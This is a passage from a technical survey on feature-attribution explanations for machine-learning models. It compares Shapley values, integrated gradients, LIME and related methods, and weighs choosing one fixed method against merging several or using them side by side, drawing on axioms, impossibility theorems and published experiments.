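Her paper doesn't discuss language models, and its evidence doesn't carry over to them. Nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that answers open-ended questions as well as a large language model does. But her argument applies when someone proposes using a language model for a task that a simpler model could do. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Under such a ban, a bank could not use a language model to score loan applications if a short list of rules scored them equally well.

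A partial version of Rudin's proposal might also work for text. She describes image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and add up the weighted similarities to make a prediction. These classifiers were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. A text classifier could have a similar final step, but a neural network that nobody can follow would still compute the similarities. Rudin's argument gives a reason to distrust explanations of a general-purpose language model but does not provide a replacement for the model, so anyone who needs an explanation still has to choose a post-hoc method.

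### Choosing a method by its axioms

Another approach is to list the properties that a good attribution should have and look for a method that has all of them. Lloyd Shapley did this for cooperative games in 1953. Let $v(S)$ be the payoff that a group of players $S$ can earn together, with $v(\varnothing) = 0$. The Shapley value, a player's average contribution over all orders of joining, is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

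- Efficiency: the scores add up to the payoff of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Linearity: if we combine two games by adding their payoffs, each player's score is the sum of their scores in the two games.

The proof starts with a game that has value 1 if every member of some set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ are dummies and get zero. Members of $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal scores, and by efficiency each score is $1/|T|$. Every game is a weighted sum of such games in exactly one way, so linearity determines the scores in every game.

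*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) considers the function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, with zero as the reference input. The output is 125 with $x_1$ alone, 1 with $x_2$ alone and 216 with both. The remaining 90 requires both features, so each gets half of it, and the Shapley values are 170 for $x_1$ and 46 for $x_2$.

Integrated gradients gives 180 and 36 instead. It satisfies versions of the same four axioms, but features can take values between "absent" and "present", and infinitely many methods satisfy the axioms once we allow such values. Further axioms can narrow the choice to one. Sundararajan and Najmi show that two of these lead to different methods, given some shared conditions such as scores that don't depend on the units:

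- Demand monotonicity selects Shapley values with a fixed reference input. It requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers that feature's score.
- Proportionality selects integrated gradients. It applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, and requires scores proportional to the features' values. In the example, 180 and 36 are in the ratio 5 to 1, like the inputs.

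Even people who prefer Shapley values must choose which version to use. The rules of a game specify what every group of players earns, but a model normally needs all its inputs. As *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) explains, anyone applying Shapley values to a model must first define what it does with only some of its features. There are three common ways to treat an absent feature: replacing it with its value in a fixed reference input, averaging over values from the data while ignoring how they relate to the features that are present (the marginal version), or averaging only over cases that share the values of the present features (the conditional version). Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional versions agree in general only when the features are independent.

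Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference with a model that outputs $y^2$ and ignores its other input, $x$. Nearly all cases in the data are $(x, y) = (1, 1)$ or $(1, 2)$, in equal numbers, so the average output is about 2.5. We want to explain the output of 25 for a very rare case, $(5, 5)$.

| Treatment of absent features | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference $(1, 1)$ | 0 | 24 |
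| Marginal | 0 | 22.5 |
| Conditional | 11.25 | 11.25 |

The conditional version gives $x$ half the credit because $x = 5$ occurs only in the rare case, so knowing that $x$ is 5 is enough to infer that $y$ is 5. Each row satisfies Shapley's axioms for its own definition of $v$. But although the model never uses $x$, it counts as a dummy only under the first two definitions.

The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of diabetes patients, and it ignored seven of the ten features. The conditional version still gave non-zero scores to those seven. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical scores, because any one value was now enough to identify the patient.

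*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general. The marginal version is true to the model, and the conditional version is true to the data. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses sex should choose the marginal version, since it assigns zero to any feature the model doesn't use. A scientist may care more about which measurements carry information about a disease, whether or not the model uses them.

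*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds another version, in which we set the present features to their values instead of observing them. Suppose education raises income. If a model uses only income, both the causal and the conditional versions give education some credit, while the marginal version gives it none. If the model uses only education, the conditional version still gives income some credit, but the causal version gives it none because changing someone's income would not change their past education.

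Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that so many versions make the uniqueness result meaningless. This seems too strong, because the axioms still turn a vague dispute into a few choices that people can state and defend. A lender explaining a loan rejection, for instance, could choose a reference input with the same age as the applicant. Age would then get a score of zero, and the explanation would cover only things the applicant could change. But the lender would have to justify that choice by the purpose of the explanation rather than by the axioms.

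Another objection is that the axioms allow scores that mislead people about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients all give credit to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. For example, suppose $x_1$ is a useful signal plus noise from a sensor, and $x_2$ measures the noise alone. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the marginal Shapley value of a feature in a linear model as its weight times its distance from its average, so $x_2$ gets a non-zero score whenever it differs from its average. Defenders can reply that the model does use $x_2$, and that an explanation of the model should report this. Again, whether the score is misleading depends on whether the user is asking about the model or about the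 world.

### Matching the method to the question

If the purpose has to settle these choices anyway, we could start from it. Han and colleagues provide a way to do this by showing that eight attribution methods all solve one problem, which is to fit a simple function $g$ to the model $f$ near an input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \underset{g \in \mathcal{G}}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

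Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of simple functions, and $\xi$ is a random disturbance to the input. The distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ of these disturbances defines the neighbourhood, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ there. For all eight methods, $g$ is linear and its weights are the attribution scores. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

| Method | How it disturbs the input | What $g$ has to match |
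|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds random noise that shrinks to zero | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Adds random noise | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | Multiplies the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the whole input by a random number close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Sets random features to zero, with weights from an exponential formula | Outputs |
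| KernelSHAP | Sets random features to zero, with weights that yield Shapley values | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Singles out one feature at a time | Outputs |

In the running example, the gradient is the slope of $x_2^2$ at $x_2 = 4$, which is 8. Integrated gradients averages the slope from 0 to 4, which gives 4, and multiplies that by the feature's value, also 4, to get 16. Each method's fit is correct for its own neighbourhood.

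The paper's "no free lunch" theorem states that no explanation is good in every neighbourhood, unless the model is itself one of the simple functions. Let

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x}\, \ell(f, g, 0, x)$$

be the largest loss of the best simple function over all inputs. However well an explanation does in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its loss reaches at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

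To see why, take the curve $x_2^2$ for $x_2$ between 0 and 8, and measure loss by the absolute error. The line $8x_2 - 16$, which touches the curve at $x_2 = 4$, is within 0.01 of it from 3.9 to 4.1. But every straight line is off by at least 8 somewhere in the full range, and this one is off by 16 at $x_2 = 0$. It is therefore a poor explanation for any neighbourhood that includes zero.

The theorem is a good argument for choosing a method by purpose, because no explanation is best until the user specifies a neighbourhood. It doesn't support merging, because the average of several linear explanations is also linear and the theorem applies to it too. It also doesn't show that an explanation will fail near the inputs the user cares about, since the neighbourhood where it fails may be far from them.

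Han and colleagues' experiments on life expectancy and home loan data fit the theory. As with infidelity, the choice of disturbance determined which methods scored well. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when the test replaced features with zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when it added noise.

Han and colleagues also propose choosing a method whose explanation recovers the model when the model is itself a simple function. For a linear model with continuous inputs, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the model's weights, while the other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. They therefore recommend the first three for continuous data, along with modified versions of integrated gradients and gradient × input that leave out the multiplication. For yes-or-no features, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and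 occlusion. None of the eight methods suits features with several discrete values.

In Ancona and colleagues' investment example, an investor can use the weights to decide where to put her next dollar, and the weights multiplied by the amounts invested to see where her capital came from. This rule requires an explanation to return the weights, so it favours the first question. The framework shows which method fits a question, but people still have to decide which question they are asking.

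Even if a question is clear, the popular methods may all answer it poorly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies questions about what a model would do if one feature changed, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of getting a loan. Its theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the reference. Linear, in the paper's sense, means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

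The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the reference lies outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour in question near the input with piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't.

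Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the feature's score to decide between two behaviours satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the test's chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is its chance of not reporting one that is absent. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest. No such test can guarantee better results than flipping a coin, which gives 50% for both.

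Two models with one feature, $x$, show how this happens. Let the input be $x = 1$ and the reference 0. Model A outputs $x$. Model B outputs $3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $2 - x$ after that. Both output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But raising $x$ slightly above 1 raises the output of A and lowers that of B. The gradient at the input is 1 for A and −1 for B, so it distinguishes them.

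Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. In general this inference is invalid, because a feature can have a Shapley value of zero even when the output is sensitive to it.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond the theorem's worst case, since training may rarely produce models like B. They prove that for a simple family of polynomials, the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong about the direction of the effect between 25% and 50% of the time on average. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every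 method was close to chance on images.

Their alternative is to test the model directly by changing a feature many times and checking whether the output changes. For ten features together, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a dependence over 90% of the time with no false alarms, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits narrow questions.

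The theorem weakens the case for choosing Shapley values for their axioms, because completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. It also limits what combining methods can achieve. The proof constructs models for which all complete and linear methods that share a reference give the feature the same score. For these models, averaging or comparing SHAP and integrated gradients with the same reference would add nothing, because their scores would be identical and equally uninformative about the question.

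### Fixing the procedure in advance

The remaining argument applies even if the chosen method isn't the best. A bank that can pick a method for each case can pick the explanation that suits it. In the running example, Shapley values rank $x_2$ first with $(0, 0)$ as the reference and $x_1$ first with $(0, 3)$. A bank could therefore choose the reference that ranks its preferred variable first, without making a false statement. A regulator who fixed the reference in advance would prevent this and make explanations comparable across applicants and banks.

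A method's name doesn't fully specify a procedure. Sarpong and Commey identify five choices that can affect an attribution: how to treat absent features, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of disturbances, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. Reporting lets readers see what someone chose, but not whether they tried several options first. Showing that would require them to commit to the choices before seeing the results.

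A fixed procedure can be wrong in the same way every time. The notices that Shanklin and colleagues analysed would consistently fail to tell some applicants which factor would help them most if corrected. But researchers can study a fixed procedure over thousands of cases, find errors like this and change the procedure for everyone. Patterns of error are much harder to detect when people choose the method case by case.

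Using a single method also doesn't guarantee stable explanations. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, compared models that differed only in the random seed used in training. Attributions for the same task had an average correlation of 0.52 across these models, although all performed well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. But the models may work differently, in which case faithful explanations should differ too. Using the same method for every model at least rules out the method as the cause of the variation.

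Relying on one method still requires choosing it, and according to Silva, practitioners often do this by personal preference. In the framework she proposed in 2025, analysts first check whether a method's explanations are faithful to the model, then whether they have other good qualities such as robustness, and finally whether they help users. This order makes sense because a user study alone could select a method that is convincing but unfaithful.

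Silva also developed a software library for comparing methods on tabular data. Ten participants tried it and reported that it gave them enough grounds to choose one method, or a short list for an expert to choose from. Their reports don't show whether they chose well. Her framework doesn't yet resolve conflicts between metrics within a step, and there are too many methods and metrics to test every combination. Han and colleagues' results suggest narrowing the search by deciding what kind of change the user cares about and dropping the metrics that test other kinds.

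Silva also found that, across various models and datasets, the cases where attribution methods disagreed most were often cases where the model performed much worse. A bank that ran only one method would miss this possible warning. It could instead run more than one, use disagreement between them to decide which applications a person should review, and still send applicants explanations from one fixed method.

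## The case for merging several explanations into one

Nobody can tell in advance which attribution method will go wrong on a given prediction, so relying on one is risky. Supporters of merging want to reduce that risk by combining several methods. The idea comes from ensembles, which average the outputs of several predictive models. If some models' predictions are too high and others' are too low, their errors partly cancel, and the average can be more accurate than any single model.

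Well-known attribution methods such as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients already average gradients taken at many inputs. Merging explanations means averaging the outputs of different methods instead.

### When an average errs less

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, prove an exact formula for what merging gains. Suppose several methods give a feature the scores $\phi^1, \dots, \phi^k$, and we combine them with non-negative weights $\omega_i$ that add up to 1. Call the merged score $\phi^\omega$. For a single score with a true value $t$, the formula is

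$$(\phi^\omega - t)^2 = \sum_i \omega_i(\phi^i - t)^2 - \sum_i \omega_i(\phi^i - \phi^\omega)^2.$$

The first sum is the weighted average of the individual methods' squared errors. The second sum measures how far the methods differ from the merged score. Because the second sum is never negative, the merged score's squared error is at most that weighted average. Decker and colleagues adapted this from a 1994 result by Krogh and Vedelsby on ensembles of neural networks.

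The table shows two cases with equal weights and a true value of 0.5.

| Two scores | Squared errors | Average error | Difference term | Merged score | Merged error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.04 and 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.04 and 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.09 |

In the first case, the methods err in opposite directions, and the merged score is more accurate than either method's score. In the second, both methods overestimate, and the merged score is less accurate than the better method's score.

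Users see the scores but not the true value, so they can't tell from the disagreement whether merging will help. If the true value were 0.1, the scores 0.3 and 0.9 would have squared errors of 0.04 and 0.64, and the merged score would have a squared error of 0.25. The formula guarantees that the merged score's error is no larger than the average of the individual errors, but it can still be larger than the best method's error. The formula also assumes that all the methods estimate the same quantity, but sensitivity and contribution in the running example are different quantities.

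### Simple and optimized averages

Researchers have to put the scores on a common scale before merging them. Decker and colleagues take the absolute value of each score and divide it by the largest absolute value from the same method. In the running example, the gradient's scores $(10, 8)$ become $(1, 0.8)$ and the Shapley values $(10, 16)$ become $(0.625, 1)$. This step discards the signs, so the scaled scores no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

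Decker and colleagues credit the two simplest rules to Rieger and Hansen (2019). One is the plain mean, which gives $(0.81, 0.90)$ here. The other gives less importance to features on which the methods disagree. For feature $j$, it computes

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\phi^i_j}{\sigma_j + \varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the methods' scores for that feature and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two methods score feature A at 0.6 and 0.8, and feature B at 0.6 and 1.0. B has the higher mean, 0.8 against 0.7. But its standard deviation is 0.2 and A's is 0.1, so if we ignore $\varepsilon$, the rule gives A a score of 7 and B a score of 4.

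This rule can also rank features highly when they hardly matter. If the two methods score feature C at 0.10 and 0.12, its mean is 0.11 and its standard deviation is 0.01, so its combined score is 11 and it ranks above A and B. A larger $\varepsilon$ would reduce this effect, but someone has to choose its value.

Decker and colleagues propose choosing the weights separately for each prediction:

1. Run all the methods on the input.
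2. Choose a quality score, such as infidelity or average sensitivity (how much an explanation changes on average when the input changes slightly), and measure it with 50 random disturbances of the input.
3. Find the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that give the merged explanation the best score.
4. Combine the explanations with those weights.

The third step is easy for any quality score that averages a squared error. The merged explanation is a weighted sum, so its squared error is a quadratic function of the weights:

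$$\min_{\omega}\; \omega^{\top} M \omega,$$

where entry $M_{ij}$ is the average product of the errors of methods $i$ and $j$. This product is positive if the two methods usually err in the same direction and negative if they err in opposite directions. Standard software finds the best weights.

In the first case in the table, the best weights are two thirds on 0.3 and one third on 0.9, which gives exactly 0.5. In the second, every weighted average lies between 0.7 and 0.9, so it is best to put all the weight on 0.7. Because putting all the weight on one method is always an option, the ideal weights can't do worse than the best single method on the score they optimize. Weights estimated from a sample may fall short of the ideal. Decker and colleagues prove a limit on the likely shortfall, and quadrupling the number of disturbances halves that limit.

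### Merging ranks on several criteria

In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) merge the feature rankings from several explanation methods instead of the scores, so the methods don't need a common scale. They combine LIME, SHAP and Anchor. Anchor finds a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. To turn that rule into a ranking, they rank a feature higher when fewer cases in the data satisfy the rule's condition on it.

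They rate each explanation on complexity, faithfulness and stability. An algorithm called TOPSIS then compares these ratings with an imaginary explanation that has the best rating on every criterion and another that has the worst. If $S^+$ is an explanation's distance from the best and $S^-$ its distance from the worst, its weight is

$$\frac{S^-}{S^+ + S^-}.$$

Each feature's score is then the sum, over the three methods, of the method's weight times $1/\text{rank}^2$. Suppose SHAP has a weight of 0.8 and the other two have 0.3 each. SHAP ranks feature A first and B second, while the others rank B first and A second. A gets $0.8 + 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.95$ and B gets $0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8$, so A comes first even though two of the three methods rank B higher.

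Chatterjee and colleagues mainly wanted the merged explanation not to be the worst on any criterion. It met that goal on a German credit dataset, where its average rank among the four explanations was 1.6 for complexity, 2.4 for stability and 2.1 for faithfulness. SHAP ranked better on stability and faithfulness but worst on complexity. On another credit dataset, the merged explanation tied with Anchor for the worst average rank on faithfulness.

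These averages come from only five or ten cases per dataset. For a given number of features, the complexity score depends only on the set of ranks, so all explanations without ties get the same score. The results also depend on the voting rule. When Chatterjee and colleagues combined the rankings with a version of Condorcet's method, which compares features in pairs, the merged explanation had the worst average complexity rank on all five datasets.

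Other researchers have merged explanations in different ways. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) derives one method that lowers complexity and another, based on Shapley values, that minimizes sensitivity. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) searches for a combination with high fidelity to the model. *A Robust Unsupervised Ensemble of Feature-Based Explanations using Restricted Boltzmann Machines* trains a small neural network to combine attributions and reports better results than basic ensembles.

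### How merged explanations perform

Decker and colleagues compared merged explanations with seven gradient-based methods on 500 photographs. They tested the weights on 200 new disturbances per photograph. The table gives the average sensitivity (lower is better) for five image classifiers.

| Network | Best single method | Plain mean | Merge optimized for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.515 (guided backpropagation) | 0.596 | 0.424 |
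| AlexNet | 0.430 (guided backpropagation) | 0.480 | 0.349 |
| ResNet18 | 0.483 (guided backpropagation) | 0.529 | 0.410 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 (VarGrad) | 0.586 | 0.505 |
| MLPMixer | 0.554 (VarGrad) | 0.663 | 0.473 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that drops negative signals as it works back through the network. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the input. (Decker and colleagues left guided backpropagation out for MLPMixer because it was unsuitable for that network.)

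The plain mean scored worse than the best individual method on four of the five networks, but the optimized merge scored better than every individual method on all five. For infidelity, which was tested with a partly different set of methods and networks, the plain mean scored worse than the best individual method every time, though once by only 0.001. The merge optimized for infidelity scored 7% to 13% better than the best individual method.

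The plain mean is still a reasonable choice, but only for someone who does not know which method will do best and cannot test them first. On VGG16, AlexNet and ResNet18, it was more stable than every method except guided backpropagation.

For most methods, the optimized weights covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1 across the photographs, and the favoured methods changed from network to network. Decker and colleagues infer that no single method can explain every prediction well. This may be right, but weights can also vary when two methods give nearly identical scores, because moving weight from one to the other then hardly changes the merged explanation.

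Merging versions of one method can also help with choosing its settings. LIME has a setting for how many image regions get a non-zero score, which users normally fix in advance. Decker and colleagues merged six versions of LIME that differed in this setting, and found that the versions with fewer regions got more weight when the object in the photograph was small. Merging these versions makes more sense than merging unrelated methods, because the versions have more similar aims.

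These gains take computing time. Finding the weights for seven methods took about one second per image for infidelity and between 8 and 37 seconds for robustness.

Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, tested merging independently with ten attribution methods, which ranked the patches of each image by importance. They combined the rankings using several voting rules. These rules work well in theory if each method acts like a voter who sees a true ranking $\pi^*$ with some noise and reports the ranking $\pi$ with probability

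$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto \exp[-\gamma\, d(\pi, \pi^*)].$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the rankings, and a larger $\gamma$ means less noise. The theory also requires the voters to be independent, which explanations of the same model are not. Xu and colleagues got similar results when they explained separate models trained on separate data, so they concluded that this hardly mattered in practice. The noise assumption mattered much more, so they also tried a filtered version that keeps only the top-ranked explanations and uses a statistical test to check whether these fit the formula.

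On photographs classified by ResNet18, they masked the 20 patches that each explanation ranked highest and scored the effect on accuracy, with lower scores being better. The filtered votes scored 0.30 to 0.32, which beat the best single method at 0.34. The plain mean scored 0.37 and the unfiltered votes 0.35 to 0.39. On a related score, based on whether masking changed the network's prediction, the filtered votes did worse than the best single method (0.37 to 0.43, against 0.34). On images of skin lesions, the filtered votes beat the best single method on both scores.

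Xu and colleagues don't know the true ranking, so they test the noise assumption using the merged ranking instead. The test therefore measures how closely the selected methods agree with their own merged ranking, not whether they are right. Some of the improvement may also come simply from dropping weak methods.

### Optimizing the score that judges the result

One objection to optimized weights is that researchers choose them to do well on a score and then use the same kind of score to show that merging works. Testing on new disturbances shows that the weights aren't fitted to one random sample, but not that the score measures what people want from an explanation.

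In the running example, the choice of disturbance determines the best weights, as well as whether the gradient or the Shapley value has the lower infidelity. For a change in $x_2$ from 4 to 3.9, the best mix of the gradient's 8 per unit and the Shapley value's 4 is 7.9, which puts 97.5% of the weight on the gradient. For a change from 4 to 0, the best mix puts all the weight on the Shapley value, so optimizing the weights means choosing a disturbance instead of a method.

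Defenders of merging can reply that the gains carry over to scores that nobody optimized, although the scores Decker and colleagues tested were closely related to the optimized ones. In their tests, weights chosen for average sensitivity also lowered maximum sensitivity on all five networks in the table. Weights chosen for infidelity with blurred patches still gave the best infidelity when the researchers replaced pixels with zeros.

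A harder test removed the pixels that each explanation ranked highest and measured the change in ResNet18's confidence in the correct class. The table gives the average change over nine levels of removal, from 10% to 90% of the pixels, and a larger fall in confidence is better.

| Explanation | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|
| Merge optimized for robustness | −10.37 |
| Merge optimized for both | −10.25 |
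| VarGrad | −9.84 |
| Guided backpropagation | −9.77 |
| Plain mean | −9.57 |
| Merge optimized for infidelity | −9.50 |

These results support both sides. The merge optimized for infidelity, a measure of faithfulness, did worse on this other test of faithfulness than two of the single methods it combined, as critics would expect. But the merge optimized for robustness did best, even though its weights didn't depend on any test of faithfulness. It can't have done well by optimizing the score used to evaluate it, though this evidence comes from only one network.

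The choice of weights can also affect what an audit finds. In *MESD*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) measure fairness using merged SHAP and LIME explanations. Their metric compares how stable the explanations are for different groups, such as Black women and white men, and a lower value means a smaller difference. On an income dataset, weighting SHAP and LIME equally gave a value between those of the two methods alone and below their mean. Popoola and Sheppard see this as evidence that merging stabilizes explanations. But LIME alone gave a lower value, so a company could make its model look fairer by giving LIME more weight, unless the auditor had fixed the weights beforehand.

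### Stable explanations that may be unfaithful

Another objection is that optimizing for robustness may favour methods that are stable because they ignore the model. In the extreme case, this optimization would give all the weight to a method that returned the same scores for every input.

Some researchers suspect that guided backpropagation has a milder version of this fault, in which the heatmap mostly traces the edges of objects in the picture. If they are right, this matters a great deal for the results of Decker and colleagues, who added methods one at a time on ResNet18. Adding guided backpropagation to the first two methods lowered average sensitivity from 0.52 to 0.43, while adding four more lowered it only to 0.41.

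Adding guided backpropagation also reduced infidelity the most, from 2.69 to 2.46, and the method did well on its own in the pixel-removal test. These results are evidence, though not conclusive, that the method is faithful. A heatmap that just outlines the main object could also do well in the pixel-removal test, because most networks need the object's pixels to recognize it.

A more direct check is to randomize some of the network's parameters and see whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it can't depend much on what the network has learned. Decker and colleagues show how to write this check as a score that fits their framework, but they don't use it in their experiments. Anyone who wants to merge explanations could run this check first and exclude the methods that fail.

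Decker and colleagues' main answer is to optimize robustness and infidelity together. On VGG16, this raised average sensitivity from 0.424 to 0.456, which was still better than any single method's. Joint optimization also protects against a method that ignores its input, because such a method would usually have high infidelity. It offers less protection against a weakness that all the methods share, so Decker and colleagues recommend combining diverse methods.

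### Merging explanations of different models

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, propose averaging the explanations of different models. They train a neural network, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which gives a case the most common class among similar cases) on the same data. Each model has its own attribution method. They scale each model's vector of scores to the same length and take the plain mean. If one model predicts the opposite class from the other two, they first reverse the signs of its scores so that all three explanations refer to the same class.

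Vascotto and colleagues measure robustness by how similarly an explanation ranks the features of neighbouring cases. On all five datasets, the merged explanation was more robust than the worst of the three models' explanations and less robust than the best. On data about bank customers, for example, the three models' explanations scored 52%, 74% and 79%, and the merged explanation scored 66%. They consider this acceptable because the merged explanation includes information from all three models.

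Vascotto and colleagues excluded LIME and SHAP as too unstable. For the neural network on the same bank data, SHAP scored only 10% on robustness. But Chatterjee and colleagues found SHAP more stable than LIME, Anchor and their own merged explanation on every dataset. Whether a method seems stable enough to include depends on the test. Vascotto and colleagues changed the case being explained, while Chatterjee and colleagues changed the data used to set up the explanation method.

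Averaging across models can also hide disagreement. Vascotto and colleagues point out that if two models give a feature a score of 0.3 and the third gives it −0.6, the mean is zero. A reader would conclude that the feature doesn't matter, although all three models use it.

This kind of merge could suit a system in which the three models vote on each decision, or a scientist who wants to know which patterns in the data don't depend on the choice of model. It is less suitable for explaining a decision that one model made. If a bank rejects an applicant using only the neural network, the merged explanation includes reasons from two models that had no part in the decision.

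## The case for using different methods side by side

A merged explanation doesn't show which method produced which score, so readers can't tell whether the methods agreed. Using methods side by side keeps their findings separate, and people defend it for two reasons. The first is that methods that address different questions tell us more together than any of them does alone. The second is that a claim is more likely to be true if it is supported by several methods that could have failed independently.

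These reasons favour different sets of methods. We want methods for answering different questions if the goal is coverage, and methods that test the same claim but have different weaknesses if the goal is confirmation.

### Covering more questions

Explanatory pluralism is the view that the world is too complex for any single explanation to describe fully. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites the philosophers Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino, Kenneth Waters and Angela Potochnik for this view. On this view, several explanations of the same thing can all be correct, because they serve different purposes or simplify in different ways.

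One way to simplify differently is to describe a system at different levels. David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who studied vision, distinguished in the 1970s between what a system computes, the steps it follows and the physical parts that carry them out. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes rectangles. Some of its parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final part checks that there are four right angles. Three methods could each explain part of this behaviour:

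- Inputs: a feature attribution gives the highest scores to the pixels around the four corners.
- Algorithm: an account of the steps says that the network finds edges, then right angles, and then requires four of them.
- Components: a circuit identifies the units that carry out each step.

Suppose the network fails to recognize a rectangle because someone has cropped one corner out of the picture. An attribution that uses the full picture as its reference input would point to the missing corner. The algorithm lets us predict that cropping any other corner would have the same effect. The circuit tells an engineer which unit to change if three corners should be enough. (The attribution covers only part of Marr's top level, because a list of important pixels doesn't say what the network computes from them.)

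Coverage also matters among methods that look only at inputs, because each can miss what another reveals. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example about identifying small creatures. We call a creature with six legs and four wings a bee. If it had three wings, we would assume it had lost one, but if it had two, we might call it a fly. We would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. For a classifier that works this way, a test of small changes would show that wings don't matter, while a counterfactual explanation would show that losing two of them does. Only a test that changed legs and wings together would show what makes the classifier answer "spider". Each of these findings is true, but a single weight for each feature could not express them all.

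*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that a network's behaviour shows what needs explaining and helps narrow down the possible mechanisms, so it is misleading to contrast studies of behaviour with studies of internal parts, as researchers often do. The network that sorts lists, for example, might work by swapping neighbours or by merging sorted halves. If each layer swaps neighbours once and there are too few layers, the network should often fail when the smallest number starts at the far end, because each layer moves it only one place. Merging gives no reason to expect this pattern. A researcher could test for the pattern without looking inside the network, and then check the result against the network's internal activity.

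Pluralism doesn't justify every disagreement between explanations. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if both have the same purpose and simplify in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Agreement as evidence

Scientists have long treated agreement between different methods as evidence. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, applied this idea to mathematical models, all of which contain false simplifications. He proposed studying a problem with several models that simplify differently but share a biological assumption. If they give similar results, the results probably don't depend on the details of any one model. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* says Levins did not intend this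 method to guarantee the truth.

His example of a robust result is that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. Three of his models supported this result. One had two distinct environments, another had a continuous range of them, and the third added simple genetics.

He also gave an example of misleading agreement. Two different sets of equations imply that species with a higher natural growth rate have smaller average populations. But in both, a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, which may not be true of real species. Adding outside predators to the simpler equations can reverse the result.

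The philosopher William Wimsatt called this kind of agreement "pseudorobustness". *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes a case from biology. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers observed a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome, using both light and electron microscopes and several ways of preparing the samples. Most scientists now think it was an artefact, partly because of what they saw with newer preparation methods.

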